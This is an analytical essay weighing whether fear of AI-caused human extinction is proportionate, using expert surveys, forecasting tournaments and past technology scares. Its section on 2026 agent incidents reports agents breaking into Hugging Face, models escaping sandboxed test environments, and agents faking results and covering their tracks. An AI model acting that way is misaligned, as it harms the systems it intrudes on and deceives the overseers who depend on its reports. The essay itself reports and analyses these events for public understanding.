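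Researchers educated in Asia were also only 84 percent as likely to respond in 2023 as the average invited researcher. If they were 40 percent of the people invited, for example, they would have been about 34 percent of respondents (0.40 × 0.84). A sample that matched the people invited would then have shown only slightly more worry, because the mix of respondents would have shifted by only about 6 points.

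This is fairly good evidence that the concern isn't peculiar to American-trained specialists, but weaker evidence about what researchers in Asia think. The survey grouped people by where they had studied, and many Asian graduates move to American universities and companies, where some may have picked up the worry. Everyone in the sample had also published at international venues, where they would have met colleagues from Berkeley and London. Part of the gap could also come from the East Asian habit of choosing the middle of a scale, which on a scale from 0 to 100 is far above 10. Comparing Asian graduates who work in Asia with those who work in the United States would help separate these explanations.

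Frey concludes that optimism about AI in Asia doesn't come from a failure to consider what could go wrong. The survey doesn't support this conclusion, because it shows only that some specialists have considered the risks. Most of the Indian or Indonesian public has probably never heard of their estimates.

One study found a faint version of the regional pattern in the answers of AI systems. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models from 33 developers the survey's general question. Models from Chinese developers gave slightly higher estimates than American ones. Kauk warns that these answers are not independent judgments, because the models have probably absorbed published surveys of experts. The result is weak evidence about the danger, but it does suggest that Chinese developers haven't trained their models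 to play it down.

Senior Chinese scientists have also put their names to international work on AI safety since the statements of 2023 and 2024. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which sets out what safety researchers should work on, lists Andrew Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Xue Lan and Zhou Bowen on its steering committee, alongside Bengio, Tegmark and the British computer scientist Stuart Russell. The Chinese scientists' participation shows that they take the subject seriously, but they could support this research even if they thought extinction very unlikely.

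Neel Nanda, a British scientist at Google DeepMind, told interviewers that AI had at least a 10 percent chance of leading to human extinction, a figure he called "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

### Whether the worried were more likely to answer

Nine in ten of the researchers AI Impacts invited in 2024 did not take part. If people who fear catastrophe are more likely to fill in a survey about the future of AI, the results exaggerate how common that fear is among researchers.

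AI Impacts has several replies, all based on the 2023 round, when 15 percent responded. The invitation described the subject only as "the future of AI progress", and the group paid people $50 to take part, which should attract researchers who don't care about the topic. About 95 percent of those who answered any question reached the end, so sceptics did not leave in large numbers when extinction came up. The most persuasive reply concerns respondents who said they had given little or very little thought to the effects of machines smarter than humans. Their median estimate was 5 percent, the same as for everyone else, and they are unlikely to have taken part because they were worried about extinction.

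These checks were done on the 2023 median of 5 percent. The response rate has since fallen by a third, and the 2024 median of 10 percent might not pass them. In their peer-reviewed report on the 2023 survey, Korzekwa and others at AI Impacts found that most groups responded at similar rates, but they compared groups such as men and women. The more worried members of each group could still have been more likely to answer.

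A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. In *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, an online discussion of the 2023 results, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano raised the possibility that worried researchers were three times as likely to respond as others. Applied to the 2024 figure of 51 percent who put the chance at 10 percent or more, that gives:

(51 / 3) / (51 / 3 + 49) = 26 percent

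Even with a bias that strong, about a quarter of AI researchers would put the chance of extinction or something like it at 10 percent or more, though the median estimate would be well below that. Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that Christiano himself now sees a "meaningful risk" of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term.

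Samples of volunteers interested in the danger tend to give much higher numbers. The Harvard audience that came to hear Soares gave a median of about 50 percent at the start of the evening, while researchers in 2023 gave a median of 5 percent on nearly the same question. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes a series of interviews that the non-profit Palisade Research filmed with current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, including Nanda. One of them, Geoffrey Irving, compared humanity's chances to a coin toss. Palisade admits that it found people through its own contacts and that those with something to say were more likely to agree to an interview. The interviews are evidence that some insiders are very worried, but they can't show how many are.

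Selection may also work in the other direction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that surveys of AI researchers may over-represent people who are optimistic about the field's potential, since less optimistic people would have chosen other careers. Their forecasts would then overstate the speed of progress, but the effect on their estimates of danger is less clear, because someone who expects powerful machines might expect them to be wonderful, dangerous or both. AI Impacts' sample probably includes too few people from the leading companies, which now publish less at the conferences it draws on.

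### What the numbers mean

AI researchers' forecasts depend heavily on how the question is worded. In 2024, AI Impacts asked researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and they gave a 50 percent chance by 2042. Asked when machines could fully automate every occupation, they gave a 50 percent chance by 2098. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the second date should not be 56 years later than the first. At least one of the forecasts must be badly wrong, and the researchers evidently don't have a settled view.

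The estimates of extinction varied less. In 2023 the median was 5 percent for both the general and dated versions of the question, and 10 percent for the version about losing control of AI. This small difference still looks like the conjunction fallacy that YouGov found in its questions about nuclear weapons, since losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction. But different people answered each version, so no individual gave contradictory answers.

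A greater difficulty is that people are bad at expressing small chances as percentages. AI Impacts discusses a 2023 study by Karger and others in which respondents first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of the chance of extinction were nearly a million times lower than usual, a reduction that would turn 5 percent into about 1 in 20 million.

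AI Impacts replies that someone who means 0.0001 percent would round it to 0 or 1, not to 5, and that many researchers gave answers far above 5 percent. It also notes that researchers who have thought a lot about the subject give similar or slightly higher estimates, even though they have presumably come across examples of rare events. These are good reasons to doubt that researchers who answer 10 percent mean "almost never", but they don't show that 10 percent is more accurate than 1 in 20 million. Giving AI researchers the "1 in X" version would at least show whether their answers shift as much as those of Karger's respondents.

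It is also unclear how many of the researchers were thinking of everybody dying. AI Impacts added "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" to the question to cover outcomes that would amount to the end of humanity even with survivors. A respondent could have imagined a world in which people live comfortably but machines make all the important decisions. AI Impacts accepts that literal extinction may account for only a small share of the estimate. Newspapers that report a 10 percent chance of extinction therefore misstate what the survey asked, as does anyone who compares this figure directly with polls about AI destroying humanity.

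### Specialists and trained forecasters

Knowing how to build an AI system doesn't make someone good at predicting its effects on the world. An extinction forecast depends on how governments, armies and companies would behave, and machine-learning researchers have no special training in predicting that. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) also found that many AI experts, though highly skilled in machine learning, had little exposure to the basic concepts of AI safety. This makes both low and high estimates of the risk less reliable, because a researcher unfamiliar with the arguments may have dismissed or accepted the danger without much thought.

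AI Impacts concedes that its respondents' forecasts are unlikely to be very reliable. It defends them by arguing that people often claim nobody who works in AI is worried, which would reassure the public if true. The survey disproves that claim even if every forecast in it is a poor guess.

Trained forecasters give much lower estimates. In a 2022 tournament held by the Forecasting Research Institute, an American non-profit, AI experts put the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 percent, and superforecasters put it at 0.38 percent. Hilliard and her colleagues cite these figures. The two groups remained far apart after months of exchanging arguments.

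Superforecasters earned the name by doing well on questions settled within a few years, such as whether a war would start or who would win an election. For those questions, it helps to start with how often similar things have happened. Nothing has wiped out humanity so far, so this approach leads to low estimates of extinction risk, which could be a mistake if machines that outperform people have no real precedent. The specialists know more about the machines but have no comparable forecasting record. Nobody has a record of predicting human extinction, so past success can't settle which group is closer to the truth. The tournament also took place before ChatGPT came out, and both groups have learned a lot since.

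The Institute has continued to ask about catastrophe. In late spring 2026 it asked its current panel about the chance of an AI disaster that kills at least 10 percent of the world's people, according to Insider.gr's Greek account of a Bloomberg article. Bloomberg considered the panel the best source available, but concluded that nobody knows whether AI will kill us all. Its next best answer was "probably not", though it found the odds still worryingly high.

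*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study of 272 AI experts from different countries, conducted in late 2025. In a Delphi study, experts answer the same questions over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing how the group responded. These experts judged that 18 of 24 risks each had a more than 10 percent chance of turning catastrophic by 2030 if the world carries on as usual. But a financial loss of more than $100 billion was enough to count as a catastrophe, and a single bad hurricane can cost that much. The study therefore shows that specialists see a real chance of serious harm soon, but not that they expect extinction.

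Specialists also disagree more with one another than they do with forecasters. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, notes that in AI Impacts' 2024 survey a quarter of researchers put the risk at 1 percent or less and another quarter put it at 25 percent or more. He concludes, correctly, that outsiders can't rely on expert consensus because there isn't one, but the lack of consensus also undermines confident reassurance. One of his readers commented that a 2 percent and a 17 percent chance of extinction would call for very similar policies. Another suggested that some low estimates assume governments will step in. If so, citing those estimates as a reason for governments to do nothing would be circular.

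### Where experts and the public differ

AI experts are much more hopeful than the public about AI as a whole. In Pew's 2025 comparison, reported by Portfolio, 56 percent of AI experts in the United States expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 17 percent of American adults.

The two groups are closer on extinction. AI Impacts polled 500 people about roughly the same outcome as in its survey of researchers. Before reading any arguments, they gave a median of 11 percent and a mean of 24 percent, compared with the researchers' 10 and 18 percent. The 500 were not a representative sample and their question differed slightly, so the match may be partly luck. Still, a hysterical public would probably give estimates several times those of researchers.

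Many researchers expect AI to turn out either very well or very badly, so they can be hopeful about it and still see some chance of catastrophe. In the 2023 survey, 68 percent thought good outcomes from human-level AI were more likely than bad ones. Nearly half of those optimists still gave at least a 5 percent chance to an extremely bad outcome such as extinction.

The public's fear of AI doesn't seem to come from overestimating how fast it is improving. In the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, the public expected less progress than the experts did in 71 percent of forecasts, according to Portfolio. For example, the experts thought generative AI would assist with 18 percent of American working hours by 2030, while the public's median estimate was 10 percent. The median expert expected much less progress than the heads of the leading AI companies do.

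In 2023, 55 percent of researchers surveyed by AI Impacts thought that people's concerns about future risks from AI were due largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of the research. This gives some support to critics who call the fear hysterical. But respondents in the same survey gave substantial odds of extinction, so many of them must believe that the public is worried for the wrong reasons about something that could happen.

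Like the public, researchers worry more about other harms than about AI catastrophe. In 2024, 83 percent thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 77 percent said the same of large-scale manipulation of public opinion. Only 46 and 43 percent said so of two scenarios closer to loss of control. In a separate survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, 3 percent named existential risk as their main concern. That survey appears to be a study by O'Donovan and others, which AI Impacts criticises for its 4 percent response rate. Its result doesn't contradict the 10 percent median, because it measured priorities rather than probabilities.

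*Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) describes how academics became wary of predictions after the "AI winters", periods when the field had a bad reputation for overpromising. It also says that some researchers now claim AI will surely surpass people at every cognitive task soon enough, yet seem to live as they did before. Critics see the same gap between belief and behaviour in the public.

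Researchers also disagree about how fast AI should progress. In 2024, 34 percent said that faster progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 34 percent said slower progress, and 29 percent said the current pace. The technology site Cybernews polled 103 researchers from 1 to 9 October 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that almost 40 percent wanted to slow the most advanced development. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), which appears to describe the same poll, reports that more than half favoured slowing or stopping it.

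In the Cybernews poll, 30 percent of researchers found it very plausible, and 33 percent somewhat plausible, that an AI able to improve itself would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. Only 8 percent found it not at all plausible. The sample was so small that chance could shift these figures by about 9 points, and people can find a risk plausible without thinking it likely. Almost half of the researchers expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run.

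### The sceptics

LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, is the most prominent researcher who rejects the danger. He has long argued that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, can't reach human-level intelligence because they learn mostly from text and don't understand the physical world well enough to plan in it. This argument is more about when the danger might arrive than whether it exists, because LeCun is working on other designs that he expects to get further.

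His other argument, which applies to any design, is that intelligence doesn't by itself create a desire to dominate. He and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador wrote in *Scientific American* in 2019 that humans have that desire because evolution favoured it in a social species, and that engineers have no reason to build it into machines. Russell and others reply, as Omohundro argued in 2008, that a machine might resist being switched off just to finish its task. LeCun thinks designers can prevent that by building limits into the machine's goals. The disagreement is therefore largely about engineering, in particular whether anyone can write limits that still hold when the machine is much better than its designers at finding ways around them.

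Gary Marcus, an American cognitive scientist, is a sceptic whose doubts about AI make him more worried about its near future. He has argued for years that neural networks are unreliable and reason poorly, and he regularly disputes claims that human-level AI has arrived or is about to. He also signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause. He wrote that spring that AI doesn't have to be superintelligent to be dangerous, since companies can do great damage by giving unreliable systems access to the outside world.

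Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the cybersecurity company SentinelOne, is more dismissive. He told CityNews' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026) that the arguments for extinction are "sci-fi" and appeal to childish thinking, and that AI companies like them because they help with recruitment. He knows the industry well, since he sits on a council that advises OpenAI on extreme risks. But his point about recruitment doesn't fit the many academics in AI Impacts' survey, who aren't recruiting for AI companies.

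## Whether the fears are out of proportion

Judging whether a fear is disproportionate requires comparing it with the danger, and polls measure only the fear. The size of a familiar danger can be estimated from its base rate, which is how often it has happened in the past. An insurer knows roughly how many houses in a thousand burn down each year, so it can tell whether a homeowner worries too much about fire. Nobody has built a machine that outperforms people at everything, so there is no record of how often such machines cause disasters, and all the evidence about the danger is indirect.

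### A century of technological doom

In *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (Palladium, April 2026), Ben Landau-Taylor argues that people in modern societies keep expecting technology to destroy them, and it never does. He finds no such popular fear during the Industrial Revolution. From the 1860s some intellectuals worried that coal would run out, but the public took little notice. The fear took hold only after the First World War, when many people concluded that ever more destructive weapons would end civilisation. People later feared nuclear fallout, overpopulation, exhausted resources, pollution, nuclear winter, global warming and, most recently, AI.

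In Landau-Taylor's account, these scares develop in much the same way. Intellectuals describe something that would end civilisation if it went to an extreme, and their reasoning is usually sound. Some of them then paint a vivid picture of it happening within a decade or two, using looser assumptions that they openly state. Campaigners, journalists and film-makers drop the caveats. After twenty or thirty years people lose interest, although nobody has refuted the original argument. He thinks the mistake is moving from "possible in principle" to "happening soon", and that people who warn about AI make it too.

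A New York Times essay from September 2026, which the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3 carried in Romanian, describes climate change, Covid-19 and AI as the largest of many recent American panics, with smaller ones over falling birth rates and the effects of smartphones. It argues that people expect to control their lives and institutions, and panic when that control looks less certain.

Landau-Taylor asks whether the habit is peculiar to the modern West, but he compares only periods of Western history and doesn't look at Japan or China, so he can't say whether it belongs to the West or to any society that industrialises. His examples do show that it is not specifically American and is older than the internet. In 1932 Stanley Baldwin, a former British prime minister, told Parliament that the next war would wipe out European civilisation. Two years earlier the British novelist Olaf Stapledon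 had imagined poison gas killing everyone in Europe. In Il Foglio's *No sooner have you prepared for one apocalypse than another one arrives* (2026), an Italian columnist also complains about successive panics. After a summer spent dreading climate change, the columnist heard people from Silicon Valley say that AI would kill everybody.

How reassuring this record is depends partly on how many scares it contains. A rule devised by the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gives a rough idea. If something has failed to happen on n occasions, and we know nothing else about it, the chance that it happens on the next occasion is 1/(n + 2). Landau-Taylor has about five main scares before AI (interwar weapons, nuclear war, overpopulation, pollution and depletion, and warming). Just Tech's *The AI Apocalypse* cites a Wikipedia list of more than 200 predicted dates for the end of the world. The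 rule gives very different answers for the two lists:

five scares: 1/(5 + 2) = 14 percent

200 predictions: 1/(200 + 2) = 0.5 percent

Most of the 200 predictions were religious, and Landau-Taylor leaves religious movements out because their members expected God to transform the world into a utopia. Torres (2026), in *Every Day Feels Like a Funeral*, adds that for most of Western history nearly everybody thought humanity was indestructible. The shorter list is therefore more relevant, but five failed predictions are too few to justify much confidence, and they don't make the chance of a sixth coming true negligible. Neither figure is an estimate of the danger from AI, because neither takes into account what else we know about AI.

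### False alarms and averted dangers

Some predicted catastrophes never happened because the warnings were wrong, and others because people acted on the warnings. Only the wrong warnings support the argument that the next one is probably wrong too.

The fear of overpopulation comes closest to a false alarm. In a 1968 book, the American biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted mass starvation in the 1970s. The world's population has more than doubled since then, and food is more abundant. New varieties of wheat and rice helped prevent famine, but farmers in Mexico and South Asia were already planting the wheat when Ehrlich's book appeared, so the panic contributed little. Fears about population growth also did harm, as they were part of the reason the Indian government sterilised millions of people in the mid-1970s, many of them under pressure.

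The ozone layer is the opposite case. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons, gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, would damage the layer that protects life from ultraviolet light. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in it over Antarctica, and two years later governments agreed in Montreal to cut production of the gases. The layer is now slowly recovering. Industry replaced the gases under an international treaty, though Landau-Taylor includes ozone depletion among the problems that "the normal operation of industry" was able to solve. He also says rich countries made pollution controls compulsory in the 1970s.

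The year 2000 computer bug is harder to classify. Many programs stored years as two digits, so they might have read 2000 as 1900. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, which fixed many real faults, and little went wrong. But Italy and other countries that prepared much less also had few problems, which suggests that people exaggerated at least part of the danger. The comparison isn't perfect, since those countries used some of the same software and benefited from repairs made elsewhere.

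Covid-19 killed millions of people, but the New York Times essay points out that infections did not keep growing exponentially, largely because frightened people stayed at home and governments acted. By the time mass vaccination began in December 2020, only a third of Americans had caught the virus. A forecast of steep growth made in March would have been wrong by December, partly because people believed it and changed their behavior.

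Nuclear war remains a danger. The Hinternet, an online magazine, argues that doomerism is a general mood that attaches itself to one object after another, but that war is the one threat that deserves it. Its essay recalls the Cuban missile crisis and other close calls. The eighty years since Hiroshima and Nagasaki without another nuclear attack are less reassuring than they sound. If the chance of a nuclear war had been 1 percent every year, the chance of getting through eighty years without one would have been:

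0.99^80 ≈ 45 percent

So the peace so far is compatible with a risk of nuclear war that most people would find intolerable. Landau-Taylor has a good point about nuclear winter, which is that smoke from burning oil wells in 1991 and Canadian forests in 2017 did not behave as the models had predicted. That makes a nuclear war less likely to kill everyone, but it doesn't make a war less likely to happen.

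AI doesn't clearly belong with either the false alarms or the averted dangers. Scientists could measure the ozone layer, and engineers could test computers for the Y2K bug by setting their clocks forward. Nobody can test as directly whether people could control a machine that hasn't been built. If nothing terrible has happened by 2040, people will probably still disagree about whether the warnings were wrong or helped prevent a disaster.

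### Survivors never see an extinction

The record of past scares has another weakness, which applies only to extinction. If a hundred planets like ours each faced a danger with a 50 percent chance of killing everyone, about fifty would survive. Historians on each of those fifty could truthfully write that their species had never gone extinct and that every prediction of its extinction had failed. They would write the same thing if the danger had been tiny. We therefore can't learn much from our own survival about how lucky we have been.

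This doesn't excuse every failed prediction. People can survive a famine, flood or war that kills a tenth of the population and write about it afterwards, so when someone repeatedly predicts such disasters and they don't happen, that is evidence against the forecaster. The argument makes history somewhat less reassuring, but it isn't evidence that the danger from AI is high.

### How predictions about AI have fared

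Forecasts of what AI systems will be able to do are easier to check than forecasts of extinction. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, AI experts gave extinction from AI a higher chance than superforecasters did. The same tournament asked about four tests of AI. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probabilities that each group gave to the results that actually happened:

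| Test of AI | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The AI results surprised both groups, and the superforecasters more than the experts. But the Institute found no evidence that the experts are also closer to the truth about extinction. The two groups were about equally accurate across the 38 resolved questions, which also covered subjects such as energy and nuclear weapons. People with good short-term records didn't consistently hold any particular view of existential risk. The four AI results also overlap, since a model that is good at MATH is likely to do well at the Olympiad. And both groups overestimated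 progress in some other technologies, expecting cheaper green hydrogen and more carbon capture than the world got.

Later forecasts of AI have also tended to be too low. In a survey described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best AI system to score 14 percent on a difficult programming test in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 percent soon after the survey closed. But Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that median forecasts for 2025 were mostly close, except on a test of hacking skills, where forecasters underestimated progress by 20 percentage points.

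Individual sceptics have made similar mistakes. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, recalls that Gary Marcus pointed out in 2022 that GPT-3 could not reliably add one trophy to two. Alexander predicted that larger models would get past such failures, and GPT-4 did. Pinker, a Harvard psychologist, wrote in 2023 that he doubted AI would improve exponentially. Alexander picked these examples to win an argument, but Pinker himself admitted in September 2026 that he had underestimated how capable language models would become, according to *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程* on the Chinese technology site IT之家.

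Some of the best-known people warning about AI have predicted larger effects than have appeared so far. The New York Times essay notes that about ten years ago Hinton said AI would end radiology as a profession, and the United States now has more radiologists than ever. In 2025 Amodei predicted that unemployment could rise to 20 percent within a few years, but there is little sign of that so far. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, suggested that AI might bring economic growth of 30 percent this decade. The American economy is growing by less than 2 percent a year, though his prediction and Amodei's could still come true.

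According to the essay, forecasters have done well on subjects with clear rules, such as programming and mathematics, but have expected changes that depend on institutions, materials and politics to happen much too quickly. Experts can therefore be too cautious about test scores while company heads are too confident about the economy. The company heads' warnings go far beyond most of the forecasts in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* by Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025).

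Even perfect forecasts of AI's abilities would not settle whether it will cause a catastrophe. Fast progress weakens one reason for calm, the belief that machines will never be capable enough to be dangerous. But the case for extinction also depends on machines acting against people's wishes, people failing to stop them, and the machines finding a way to kill everyone. Pinker argues that any intelligent system is limited by what it can learn from observation and experiment. Alexander replies that newer models are better at nearly everything and that nobody has given a good reason for progress to stop just short of human ability. Both could be right, because a machine much cleverer than people might still need months of laboratory work to make a new weapon, which would give people time to notice. It would face fewer delays in attacking computers, because it could do nearly all the work in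 software.

### What AI agents did in 2026

Some of the feared behaviour has already appeared in a mild form. In July hundreds of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share code and AI models. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged a serious incident but says a lawsuit over the break-in has no merit. Anthropic has disclosed that its Claude models escaped supposedly sealed test environments and got into other organisations' systems, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

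METR, an American non-profit that tests advanced AI, helped document the Hugging Face break-in and is investigating the incidents at Anthropic. Its president, Chris Painter, told senators on 30 September that policymakers needed reliable information about what people have observed AI systems doing (*Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, 2026). In May, METR had published a report on AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, the report listed 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, for example by faking results or trying to cover their tracks.

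These incidents are good evidence that companies don't fully control their most capable systems. In *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*, Krishnan (2026) reports Painter's warning that agents now do so much, so fast, that people often can't supervise them in detail, and companies rely on other AI systems to watch them. Singal says in *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony* that OpenAI didn't notice the July break-in until Hugging Face told it. If so, a company can lose track of hundreds of its own agents at once.

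To wipe out humanity, an AI system would have to keep running while people tried to shut it down and have some means of killing billions of them, and none of the reported incidents came close to either. The agents were trying to do well on a test, in OpenAI's case with the usual safeguards switched off, and nobody has reported that they were trying to hurt people. The company could stop the agents once it found out.

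The number 44 is also hard to interpret without knowing how many tasks the agents carried out. Misbehaviour was fairly common if they carried out a few thousand, but extremely rare if they carried out a hundred million. METR could study only what the companies let it see. The total will probably rise as more people look for such behaviour, even if agents behave no worse. METR wants future investigations to establish whether an agent would have done something more serious in different circumstances, which would be more informative about the danger than a longer list of incidents.

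### One percent of eight billion

Some people argue that the fear is proportionate even if catastrophe is unlikely, because so many people would die. With about 8 billion people alive, a 1 percent chance of extinction gives:

0.01 × 8,000,000,000 = 80 million expected deaths

A 1 percent chance of human extinction amounts to about 80 million expected deaths, roughly as many as in the Second World War. "Expected" means the average over many imaginary cases, where everybody dies in one case out of 100 and nobody dies in the other 99. The yearly figure depends on the period the 1 percent covers. If it covers the next hundred years, the average is 800,000 deaths a year, fewer than the roughly 1.2 million on the world's roads. This calculation leaves out the loss of future generations, who would never be born.

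The main objection is that nobody knows whether the chance is 1 percent. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* argues that people in Silicon Valley assign probabilities to things they have no way of estimating. It adds that most insiders who predict doom know very little about the fields where they imagine it starting.

Multiplying a guess by 8 billion makes it look more solid than it is. Suppose one person puts the chance of extinction at 10 percent and another at 1 in 10 million. The first guess gives 800 million expected deaths and the second gives 800. Averaging the two guesses still gives about 5 percent, or 400 million expected deaths. The exact value of the lower guess has almost no effect on that result, however good the reasons for it. Anyone could use the same method to make any imaginary danger look urgent by giving it a 1 percent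 chance.

But governments can't avoid the question by refusing to name a number, since a government that does nothing about AI is acting as if the chance is very small or as if nothing useful can be done. One way round the problem is to ask how likely extinction would have to be for a particular precaution to be worth its cost. Suppose a safety programme costs 10 billion dollars and would halve the risk, and a government normally spends up to 1 million dollars to save a life. The programme then has to save 10,000 expected lives:

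0.5 × chance × 8,000,000,000 = 10,000

chance = 1 in 400,000

A government that thought the chance was higher than 1 in 400,000 should pay for the programme. The claim that the programme would halve the risk is a guess, and a badly designed rule could cost far more than 10 billion dollars. Still, it is easier to judge whether the chance is above or below 1 in 400,000 than whether it is 1 percent or 10 percent.

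### Claims that go too far

Several claims on both sides are stronger than the evidence for them. Lewis claims in the CSIS essay that every earlier panic of this kind turned out to be mistaken. But the warning about the ozone layer was also a modern alarm about technology, and it was right.

In *There's ZERO Chance of AI Doom By 2050*, Shapira interviewed the technology commentator Prakash Narayanan, who put the chance of AI doom by 2050 at "literally zero". Narayanan argues that no single system can take control of the future, because AI has many competing owners and somebody has to pay for every data centre. That is a reason to think the chance is lower, but competition can't reduce it to zero. Narayanan also said that all biological creatures might die, and gave a 5 percent chance that by 2050 every human body will have been discarded for a silicon replacement, which many people would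 call the end of humanity.

In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, Pinker (2026) mocks AI 2027, a forecast that Alexander co-wrote. Pinker gives Alexander's estimate that AI has between a one in five and a one in three chance of extinguishing humanity, and adds that the authors' most likely year was 2027, then about six weeks away. But 2027 was their most likely year for human-level AI to arrive, not for extinction. In the forecast's extinction ending, which Pinker quotes at the start of his essay, people die in mid-2030.

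The title *AI 2027* made it easy to think that the report promised human-level AI in 2027. Its authors' median dates ranged from 2028 to 2032, and they later had to add a note correcting the misunderstanding. The title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, goes further by presenting extinction as certain. No forecast, experiment or incident so far supports that certainty about a machine nobody has built.

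Coxon wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He could speak for colleagues he knew, but many AI researchers think the risk is very low. Marcus, who takes the warning seriously, told his readers that Coxon was exaggerating what AI is likely to do soon. Alexander wrote to Pinker that an OpenAI model had recently solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for fluid flow. The New York Times essay, written the same month, says the solution was still in dispute and that some mathematicians wondered whether the model had answered the right part of the question.

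Some people who take the warnings seriously also rely too much on credentials. The commentator Andrew Doyle contrasts the AI researchers, whose credentials are formidable, with alarmists such as Guy McPherson, who predicted that humans would be extinct by 2026. But McPherson had credentials too, as a professor of ecology, and so did Ehrlich, a biologist at Stanford.
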